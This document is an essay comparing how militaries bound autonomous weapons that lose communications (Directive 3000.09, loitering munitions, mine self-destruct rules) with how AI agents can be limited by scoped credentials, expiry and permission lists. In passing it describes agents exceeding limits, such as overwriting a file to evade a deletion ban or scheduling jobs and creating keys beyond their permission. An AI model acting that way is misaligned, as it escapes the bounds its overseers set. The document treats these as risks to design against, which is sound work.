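# Military autonomy without communications as a precedent for overseeing AI agents

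## Military machines out of contact and AI agents working alone

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon or vehicle to carry out part of a mission without instructions from a person. In May 1943 aircraft began dropping the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that used underwater microphones around its middle to locate a German submarine and steer into it. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, former US deputy secretary of defense Work (2021) counts Fido as the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions. The crew could not correct the torpedo once it was in the water, so they could control it only before the drop.

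AI agents create a similar situation in offices. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using ordinary software tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database, without a person approving each step. Someone who gives an agent a job in the evening and reads the outcome the next morning has to control it in advance, much as Fido's crew did. Armed forces have been doing this for about eighty years, and it is reasonable to ask whether their methods would work for agents too.

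### How a force loses contact with a weapon

A remotely operated weapon has an operator who actively controls it from somewhere else. A typical example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that can carry missiles and bombs. Its basic crew consists of a pilot, who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second member who operates the cameras and other sensors. According to the 178th Wing, a unit of the US Air National Guard, a team at a forward airfield handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight between antenna and aircraft. A crew in the continental United States runs the rest of the mission by satellite. A crew deciding on a strike must be able to receive images from the aircraft and send commands to it.

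Several things can break this exchange. An enemy can jam it by broadcasting noise on the frequencies the drone's receiver uses, until the receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. Hills block direct radio, and so does the curve of the earth once the drone has flown far enough. A satellite relay can reach a drone beyond the horizon, but it gives the enemy another signal to attack. Sometimes the force itself stops transmitting, because a machine's transmissions can reveal its position. Operations in which jamming, distance, terrain or the need for silence prevents contact are *communications-denied*. When a remotely operated machine stops receiving its control signal, operators call this *lost link*. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of weapon failure, alongside coding errors and human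 error, and drone crews in Ukraine have had to treat jamming as routine.

A military force that expects to lose contact with a machine can abandon the mission or let the machine continue part of it alone. The second option is a form of *delegated authority*, which is permission to act that a person gives to a subordinate or machine while remaining accountable for its use. The limits the person sets before the machine starts are called *pre-authorized bounds*.

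The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, says that weapons that find and attack targets by themselves are expected to be used in operations with poor communications or none. Putting the necessary judgment on board is difficult. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, explains that the most capable AI models need more memory and power than a small drone can carry. A drone that relies on them therefore needs a link to computers elsewhere, which an enemy can also jam. Smaller models fit on board but can do less. GovAI expects at least one to three years to pass before models as capable as today's best fit on most drones. Even then, the models would have to become fast and dependable enough for combat.

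### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" in which a weapon senses, decides and acts. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only targets a person has chosen. With a human *on the loop*, it chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a human *out of the loop*, it chooses and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to three categories in US policy, which depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the weapon's technical sophistication.

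A *semi-autonomous weapon* (human in the loop) is intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An example is the heat-seeking AIM-9 missile, first used in combat in 1958. The pilot picks an aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself toward it.

An *operator-supervised weapon* (human on the loop) is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement. Aegis, the system that defends American warships against aircraft and missiles, has an automatic mode for raids too large for its crew to handle. In that mode it selects and engages targets by itself, but the crew can quickly take back control. Work considers being able to do so especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

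An *autonomous weapon* (human out of the loop) is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy is one, as its manufacturer openly acknowledges. It is a *loitering munition*, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and then strikes it. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours until it detects emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then home in on the source and attack.

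The three categories overlap. The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so Aegis in its automatic mode and the Harpy fall under the same definition. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on who chose the target, even if nobody can intervene after launch. A pilot cannot call back an AIM-9 after firing it, but the missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the aircraft it is chasing. Work distinguishes the two types by the order of events: a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. Losing contact therefore matters most for a supervised weapon whose supervisor is somewhere else. Without a link, nobody can supervise the weapon, and it operates with the human out of the loop rather than on it until contact returns.

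Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The Department of Defense uses the term for a discrete collection, such as a particular tank formation or flotilla, and not for a general class of targets or a model of tank. An operator who assigns a weapon to the column now on the coast road has therefore selected a target group. A weapon that can work from an instruction to attack enemy tanks in general is autonomous, because the operator has not selected a specific group.

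Even officials can misunderstand the policy. CSIS quotes a US Army colonel, then in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said in 2021 that policy required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle. The policy had no such requirement and did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". There is also no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what the term means, when the Pentagon was pressing to put AI into more of its weapons.

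### How much an agent can do alone

An AI agent consists of a model and a program around it that developers call a scaffold. The model takes in the task and a record of previous steps, then proposes an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

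METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how large a job an agent can manage in this way. Its unit is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*: the time that people with the relevant expertise typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. The calculation, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with the people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes an average of the successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

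P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter. If b were 1, a value chosen here only for easy arithmetic, the agent would reach 80% reliability on tasks a quarter as long as its headline figure.

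In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The figure measures how long the work would take a skilled person, not how long the agent runs, so an agent's horizon and its running time can differ. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working at four times human speed would finish a 27-hour task in a little under seven hours. The horizon also doesn't count actions. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work could easily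 be split up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 27-hour figure is only a rough estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

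METR's time horizon is based mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. In its November update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment, and they did worse. In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

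### Two invented cases

Suppose an officer wants to destroy the vehicle-mounted radars that guide an enemy's air defences. She knows that some are in a certain valley, but not how many or where they have parked. She marks the valley on a map and launches a loitering munition with a stored library of radar signatures. Enemy jamming cuts the communications link as the munition enters the valley. From then on it circles, compares what its sensors pick up with the library, and dives when it finds a match. The officer cannot call it off if friendly troops enter the valley ten minutes later, and she will not find out in time if one of the vehicles has parked beside a clinic.

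Under the US definition, this is an autonomous weapon because "radar vehicles in the valley" describes a class of target within an area. If she had picked out one group of vehicles on a reconnaissance image and launched a weapon meant to strike only those, it would have been semi-autonomous.

In the other case, a company's cloud storage bill has been growing for years. At six in the evening, an engineer tells an AI agent to delete files nobody needs, move seldom-used ones to a cheaper tier, and leave a summary. He gives it access to the account and goes home. The agent lists the folders, reads their names and dates, and checks which programs still open which files. At three in the morning, it comes to a folder with "old backup" in its name. The folder may be useless, or it may hold the only surviving copy of some customer records. The network is working and the agent could send a message,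 but the engineer is asleep.

Most of that night's work is short in METR's sense, since it repeats one small decision about a file many thousands of times. Working out which programs depend on which folders is closer to a long task. Either way, the engineer's instruction has the same form as the officer's. He has described a kind of file, "what nobody needs", and left the agent to decide which files fit. If he had listed the files to delete, the agent would have been something like a semi-autonomous weapon.

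### The argument from precedent

The likeness between the two cases suggests an argument:

1. In both cases a person grants authority to a machine and cannot step in later.
2. Military limits on such authority have worked.
3. The conditions that made those limits work also hold for AI agents.
4. Therefore, the same limits should govern AI agents.

Most of these limits are authorized in advance. They specify what the machine may act on, where and for how long, and what it does if it loses contact. Armed forces also keep a *log* of what the machine sensed, decided and did, which people review afterwards. The conclusion concerns these kinds of limit, not their particular values, so it does not imply that a storage agent should have nine hours because a Harpy does. The argument also does not depend on military rules already covering such an agent, and the US directive excludes systems that are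 not weapons.

The word "worked" also needs a definition. The Department of Defense defines unintended engagements as force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. It aims to reduce their probability and consequences to acceptable levels while still completing missions. It expressly does not aim for the lowest possible risk, which a force could reach by never firing. By that standard, a limit can work and still let some mistakes through. For the engineer, the equivalent of an unintended engagement is the deletion of a file he would have kept.

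Work strongly endorses the second premise, writing that American weapons with autonomous functions have proved "effective, reliable, and safe in combat" over eight decades. But most of those weapons are semi-autonomous, and he says the United States has pursued fully autonomous ones only for rigidly prescribed situations.

The third premise depends on those situations. CAPTOR, for example, was an American Cold War mine that lay anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Work rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low because there was nothing civilian at that depth to hit, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and kept away. Only the second reason is a feature of the mine; the first depends on where the Navy meant to put it, and the third on what its own side knew. For the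 third premise to be true of the engineer's agent, something about the company's storage, or about the people who use it, has to keep the risk of unintended harm low, as the empty deep sea did for CAPTOR.

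## Deciding in advance what the machine may do

Before the CAPTOR mine went into the water, the Navy made the choices that kept it safe. Such pre-authorized bounds are easy to confuse with approving a machine's actions one at a time or giving it a general goal.

### Bounds, approvals and instructions

Under live approval, the engineer's storage agent would message him before each deletion and wait for an answer. He would see the actual file, with its name and date, and could refuse, but he would be up all night. Instead, he gave the agent a general instruction to delete files nobody needs. This took him one sentence, but it left the agent with the hard part of working out which files nobody needs. A bound would be "delete nothing outside the folder called *temp*". To write it, he would have to think about his folders before he went home. After that, whether the agent may delete a file would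 no longer depend on the agent's own estimate of whether anyone needs it.

A rough test of a bound is whether another person, or a simple program, can check an action against it without knowing how the machine chose that action. "Files nobody needs" fails this test as a limit on deletions. Many real limits pass only in part. When the officer sets her munition to attack radar vehicles in the valley, anyone with a map can check whether a strike was in the valley, but the munition itself has to identify the radar vehicles. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. On that view, a bound removes some discretion, and the question for any set of bounds is how much remains.

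Limits also differ in how they are enforced. If the munition's fuze will arm only inside the valley, the munition cannot explode anywhere else, whatever its sensors detect. The agent will probably comply if the engineer writes "never touch customer records" in its instructions, but that limit works only if the agent follows it correctly.

### What counts as selecting a target

The most important limit in US weapons policy concerns the choice of target. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The 2012 text defined target selection as the "determination" that a force is to engage a particular target or group, and the 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target or group for engagement.

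Taken alone, the new word is looser. Identifying a tank can mean only recognizing one, and the same glossary lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets, track them, rank the ones an operator has selected, and time its shot. The definition therefore depends on the words "for engagement". Selection means deciding that the weapon is to hit a particular tank, and with a semi-autonomous weapon a person has to make that decision.

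The 2012 text also used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it, and the revision added a definition. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a clause-by-clause commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the most significant clarification in the revision because the phrase had caused considerable confusion. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 text.

Under this definition, whether a launch counts as autonomous can depend on what the officer knows. Suppose two officers each program a munition to fly to the same wood and strike tanks there. One has just watched ten tanks drive in, while the other has seen nothing and is guessing. The software and coordinates are identical, but the first officer has selected a particular formation, so that launch is a semi-autonomous use of the munition. The second has specified only a type of vehicle and a place to look,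 so that launch is an autonomous use. Inspecting the munition would not reveal the difference. The directive deals with this by regulating use as well as design. Commanders may not employ a weapon outside its approved category without specific approval.

A further difficulty arises when software chooses the targets before a weapon is launched. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a program that sends coordinates to a missile cannot be one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon nevertheless looks for autonomy in the drone or missile and overlooks the program commanding it. The paper proposes a definition that would cover any agent, in a munition or in the software directing a force, that can select and engage targets without a person. Horowitz and Kahn do not count today's targeting software as a weapon, because people decide whether to pass its recommendations to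 the crews who operate the weapons. Both positions depend on whether people really make that decision. If an officer approves a list of two hundred coordinates in a minute, it is hard to say that she has selected two hundred targets.

### Two senior reviews and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said in remarks reported by the trade publication Breaking Defense that neither review covers laboratory work or field experiments. A prototype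 can therefore be fairly advanced before officials this senior have to review it.

At the first review, officials judge the design and plans. They verify that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that someone has planned realistic tests and begun a legal review. The second review requires demonstrations. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behavior. Operators must have training that covers the weapon's limitations. Someone must also be monitoring its surroundings, data and use for changes that could make it fail.

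Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. Both kinds are exempt because a person has either chosen the target or can stop the weapon.

The rule on changed systems is the most interesting part of the directive for the argument from precedent. An approval covers a weapon for a certain use, and it lapses if there is a substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or in the countermeasures its makers expect from an enemy. The changed weapon then has to go through both senior reviews again. A munition approved for attacking ships at sea would need new approval before the Navy adapted it to hunt vehicles in towns, even if its guidance code hadn't changed.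 Scharre calls the rule a particularly consequential addition. A separate rule requires fresh testing when a system's operating state changes, and the Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as one way that might happen. The directive doesn't say how large a change must be to count as "substantial", so much depends on who decides whether a modified weapon goes back for review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. The 2023 text lets any one of them request a waiver and drops the legal review exception from the waiver clause, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

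### The sentence about lost contact

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as missiles on a drone, to be designed so that if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" any target or target group that an authorized person had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could finish an attack its pilot had ordered, but it could not select a new target on its own.

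The 2023 text has no such sentence. It mentions degraded communications only in its definition of failure, as one possible cause.

Arguably, removing the sentence changed nothing of substance. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still applies when the link is lost, so the operator must still have selected the targets. A drone built to start choosing its own targets when jamming begins has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text states more clearly than the old one that a weapon with any such mode needs senior review. The old sentence was not a ban either, since a developer who wanted a drone to choose its own targets after losing contact could have asked for senior approval in 2012, just as in 2023. Breaking Defense quoted Horowitz telling reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", and Lawfare also presented it as mainly a clarification. Scharre, who said he would comment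 only on the most significant changes, does not discuss the missing sentence.

However, the definition does not cover everything the old sentence did. It classifies weapons by what their designers intend, whereas the old sentence required designers to prepare for lost communications. Suppose a software fault makes a drone pick a new target when its signal drops. Nobody intended that, so the drone still counts as semi-autonomous. The general duty to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level applies, but it is weaker than a requirement that the design rule them out.

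Another change in 2023 made communications links more important. Under the 2012 text, supervised weapons were exempt from senior review only when they defended places or vehicles with people in them. Scharre points out that those people could physically shut down a malfunctioning weapon. The 2023 text extends the exemption to weapons that defend a base from somewhere else and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. If jamming cuts off the supervisor of one of these weapons, there may be nobody nearby to shut it down.

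An updated directive could restore the sentence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5 to update the directive, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but operators can do neither when they lose the communications link.

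### Two hard cases

An officer might select a formation of ten tanks and fire a rocket at it. The rocket releases a dozen submunitions, small guided weapons that each search the ground for a tank. Nobody decides which submunition hits which tank, but the attack is still semi-autonomous because the officer selected the formation. The 2012 text expressly allowed for semi-autonomous submunitions.

But the submunitions carry only a description of tanks, so hitting that particular formation depends on the officer's aim and timing. For munitions that find their target after launch, the directive relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on, but it sets no minimum probability. If another unit's tanks cross that area, the submunitions may attack them, and the weapon would still belong to the same category.

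In the second case, the target changes. An officer selects a truck carrying enemy soldiers and launches a missile. Before it arrives, the soldiers climb out and surrender, and medics begin loading wounded people into the truck. The missile hits the truck she chose, but her reason for choosing it no longer holds. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't address this change, because it depends on who selected the target, not on whether that person would select it again. The directive does require weapons to stay within operational constraints consistent with the operator's intentions, and to stop or seek further input if they can't, but this helps only if the missile can detect the change.

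Whether a file is safe to delete can change in the same way. Nobody may need a certain folder at six o'clock, but at two in the morning a colleague in another country starts restoring a database from it. A list of deletions approved at six would still include the folder. Unlike the missile, the agent can easily check again just before acting.

### The case for deciding early

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a commentary for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, that people should exercise most of their judgment when they design a system. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see a white van that may hold explosives or a family. He argues that a tired, frightened person deciding in seconds is a poor safeguard. If cues such as the van's movements are regular enough to guide a soldier, he says, engineers can in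 principle build them into a model.

He adds that every rule for such cases trades missed threats against harm to innocent people, and that commanders should settle the balance beforehand. A simple formula shows what they would be settling. Let p be the probability that the van is armed, M the cost of letting an armed van pass, and W the cost of striking a harmless one. Striking has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which means when

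p > W / (W + M)

If commanders consider a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed threat, the system should hold fire unless p, the probability that the van is a threat, exceeds 0.9. They can choose that ratio in advance, with lawyers present, but they cannot fix p then because it depends on the van.

The obvious objection is that designers cannot foresee every situation, and a model may be confidently wrong about p in one they did not anticipate. Santoro replies that a person under pressure would hardly do better. That reply is fair when both must decide immediately with the same information, but weaker when the decision can wait or the person has information the system lacks. A design mistake is also repeated in every copy of the system.

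Santoro relies on both a system's design and its operators. He wants them to monitor it for signs that it is failing as a whole, and to step in when it is. Jamming prevents operators from doing either, which leaves only the design.

Santoro's argument also supports the engineer less than it supports the officer, because he accepts that human oversight can work as a backstop where errors are visible, people can revisit decisions and delay is tolerable. The storage agent can leave a doubtful folder until morning at the cost of one more night's storage.

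Some legislators want more control during operations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that would define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safes for manual control. Read literally, those requirements would be hard for a loitering munition to meet when its communications are jammed.

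### Permissions for an agent

Developers can limit what an agent does in four main ways. The simplest is to restrict its tools. If the scaffold offers commands for listing and moving files but none for deleting them, the agent cannot delete files. Giving the agent a general command line removes much of this restriction, because the agent can use it to do almost anything its account permits.

The second is a *scoped credential*, a digital key that permits only named actions on named resources. The agent presents the key with each request, and the storage service checks the request against the key's permissions before carrying it out. A key might allow reading everywhere but deletion only in *temp*. Because the check happens outside the agent, it still applies when the agent is mistaken or manipulated.

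Developers can also run the agent in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine with a copy of the data and no internet access, so that mistakes damage the copy rather than the original. Finally, they can list forbidden actions. Such a list is simple to write, but it is easy to leave something out. For example, an agent barred from deleting a file might overwrite it with an empty one. A list of permitted actions fails more safely, because anything its author forgot remains forbidden.

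The Pentagon's rule on changed systems would be demanding if companies applied it to AI agents. Replacing an agent's underlying model changes its algorithms, connecting it to a new database changes its environment, and asking a storage agent to manage user accounts changes its mission. Each change could require a new review, whereas today an engineer might make it in an afternoon.

### The two jobs written out

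Leaving aside limits on time and amount, the officer and the engineer might write their bounds as follows.

| | Officer's loitering munition | Engineer's storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| May act on | Vehicles whose signals match the radar library | Files nobody has opened for two years |
| Where | Inside the marked valley | Inside folders its credential opens |
| Permitted actions | Search, then strike once | List, read, move, delete |
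| Must leave alone | Sites on a no-strike list | Customer records and anything labeled a backup |
| If in doubt | Do not strike | Leave the file and report it |
| Recovery | No counterpart | Keep deleted files for 30 days |
| New powers | No counterpart | Create no keys, scheduled jobs or other agents |
| Disclosure | No counterpart | Send no data outside the account |
| Senior approval | Two reviews before use | No counterpart required |

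The munition needs no line about new powers because it can affect the world only once and in only one way. An agent with a command line could schedule a deletion for next week, after its permission has ended. A strike cannot be undone, whatever bounds are set, but a 30-day holding period makes many of the agent's mistakes reversible, so the engineer does not have to foresee them all.

Even the first line matches less well than it seems. A radar signal is good evidence of a radar, although an enemy can use decoys. A file's age shows only that nobody has opened it, and a company may still need unopened tax records or its last surviving backup. The "old backup" folder could pass the two-year test, and the fourth line would protect it only because somebody put "backup" in its name.

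## Limits on time, area and amount

The officer's written bounds allow her munition to strike a radar vehicle in the valley tonight or next week, regardless of when she last looked at the valley. Suppose she launches at six o'clock because the only road in is empty. By eight there may be ambulances on the road, and the munition could hit a radar vehicle beside them while staying within its bounds.

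Permission of this kind depends on facts that somebody checked before granting it, and some of those facts will change. Armed forces therefore also limit how long a weapon may act, how large an area it may cover and how many times it may strike.

### How a safe permission goes stale

Suppose the attack is safe as long as no civilian vehicle enters the valley, and that one enters every ten hours on average, at unpredictable moments. The chance that at least one has entered within t hours of the officer's last look is

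P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the average number of arrivals per hour, here 0.1. A homing missile flying at 250 metres per second toward a target 75 kilometres away arrives in five minutes, and the chance that a civilian vehicle has entered by then is 0.8%. A Harpy can circle for nine hours, by the end of which the chance is 59%. The officer made the same check in both cases.

The longer flight also means that she has to know about people across a much larger area to be sure that nobody will walk into the attack. A family walking at 5 kilometres an hour can reach the target within five minutes only if they start within about 400 metres of it. In nine hours they could come from 45 kilometres away, which makes the area more than 11,000 times as large.

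The formula also shows how long a permission should last. If commanders will accept a chance ε that a civilian vehicle has arrived, the permission should end after

t = −ln(1 − ε) / λ

hours. For a 5% chance that is 31 minutes. Someone still has to choose ε, and the Department of Defense directive puts a senior official in charge of overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. Estimating λ is harder, because the officer may know little about who uses the road.

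The smaller the area, the longer the permission can safely last. If vehicles are equally likely to turn up anywhere in the valley, confining the munition to half of it halves λ, and the permission can safely last twice as long. A limit on the number of strikes doesn't affect whether civilians arrive, but it limits how much harm the weapon can do if they are there, and a munition with one warhead has this limit built in.

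Real traffic is less random than the formula assumes. If farmers drive out at dawn, six hours starting at ten in the evening may be safer than one hour starting at seven in the morning. A permission can allow for this by ending at a set time of day instead of after a fixed number of hours.

### Mines that have to become harmless

The oldest treaty rules of this kind concern sea mines. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids laying unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The hour does not start while a crew stays with its mines. A time limit on anything that moves also limits the area it can reach. For example, a mine drifting at 2 kilometres an hour can travel 2 kilometres in an hour, compared with 48 in a day.

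The convention lets anchored mines stay dangerous for longer, but they must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings. The people who laid them could warn ships about a minefield whose position they knew, but not about a mine that had drifted away. The same article bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark.

The convention has been weak as law. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. One reason is a clause that made it binding only if every country in the war had joined. It also covers only contact mines, which excludes CAPTOR and other modern mines that respond to a ship's sound or magnetic field. The article still finds that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

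For land mines, the most precise figures are in the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It sets standards for *remotely delivered* mines, which artillery fires or aircraft drop, because troops who scatter mines from a distance cannot fence them in or record exactly where each one landed. A remotely delivered anti-personnel mine must have a mechanism that destroys it and a separate backup that makes it inoperable by using up something it needs, such as a battery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

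If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its standard, the backup has to disable 990 of the remaining 1,000. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no such percentages and requires self-destruction or self-neutralization only "to the extent feasible".

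These periods are much too long for anyone's knowledge of an area to stay up to date. At one civilian vehicle every ten hours, 72 would enter the valley in 30 days. The protocol mainly limits how long mines go on killing after an army has lost interest in the ground. The mines still need to be cleared, since nobody can tell from a distance which ten of the 10,000 still work.

The backup is the part of the protocol most useful for other machines. A mine with a flat battery stops working without having to receive a message or detect a change. *Expiry*, the automatic end of a permission after a set time or amount of use, works best the same way, because it then does not depend on a working link or on someone remembering to switch the machine off.

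### The American rule for weapons that search

The Pentagon's 2023 directive applies the same idea to weapons that look for their own targets. Testing, training and tactics must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't do so, it must end the engagement or get operator input before continuing. Scharre notes that the 2012 version of the directive limited only time. He takes the new wording to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

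The rule sets no numerical limits. A commander who intends a munition to search a whole province for nine hours complies if the munition stays in the province and stops on time. The rule therefore prevents a weapon from exceeding the commander's intention but doesn't restrict what the commander can intend. Scharre also points out that the 2012 text required the Pentagon's testing to "ensure" that weapons behaved properly, which is a stricter requirement than "sufficient confidence".

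If an engagement begins only when the munition has found a radar, the hours it spends searching would not count toward the time limit, even though the officer's information goes out of date during them. Scharre's reading avoids this problem by applying the limits to the weapon as a whole.

Jamming disrupts area limits more than time limits. A munition can measure time with an onboard clock, which jamming does not affect. To check whether it is still inside its permitted area, it needs its position, which many weapons get partly from satellite navigation signals that an enemy can jam or imitate. An officer who expects heavy jamming therefore has reason to rely more on a short time limit than on an exact boundary.

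The Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive, so the rule does not cover the weapons that wait longest. It also excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", the military systems most like the engineer's agent. They operate on computers, can copy themselves or leave programs behind, and cannot run out of fuel. The precedent for limits on time and area therefore comes almost entirely from physical weapons.

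### The Red Cross proposal and the treaty talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, proposed international limits on autonomous weapons in May 2021. It wants states to ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. It also recommends confining their use to situations without civilians or civilian objects, and requiring effective human supervision with the ability to intervene.

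Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose a specific target or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. Under the law of war, that person must still judge whether the attack is lawful. Limiting the attack's duration, area and scale keeps that judgment possible.

Limiting target types also helps keep a permission valid for longer. The Red Cross suggests restricting these weapons to objects that are military "by nature". An air-defence radar, for example, will still be a military object tomorrow. But a truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, which can change in a minute, as it did with the truck that medics took over. A nine-hour search for radars therefore depends on fewer changeable facts than one for trucks, although a civilian can come near either.

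Computer files differ in the same way. A program's temporary files are disposable because the program can make them again. An old contract is disposable only if nobody will need it, and a lawsuit can change that at any time. Permission to delete temporary files can therefore safely last longer than permission to delete old documents.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. These limits are close to the Red Cross list, but each state decides when they are necessary, and the text is not binding. The United States and Russia have opposed a new treaty.

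The group's mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a binding limit. A new protocol would take effect only six months after 20 states accepted it, so nothing the conference adopted could bind a government before 2027.

### A drone with a map

In January 2026 a small drone flying over a test range in Sweden detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, adds that people set the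 parameters and pressed the start button, and that a pilot on standby never had to step in.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the software chooses a target. A small vision model detects and classifies objects about 30 times a second. The software estimates where each object is, scores it by criteria that people set before the mission, and sends the drone toward the one with the highest score. If a better target comes into view on the way, the drone can switch to it without human approval. People also decide where the drone can look, but the software chooses what to hit.

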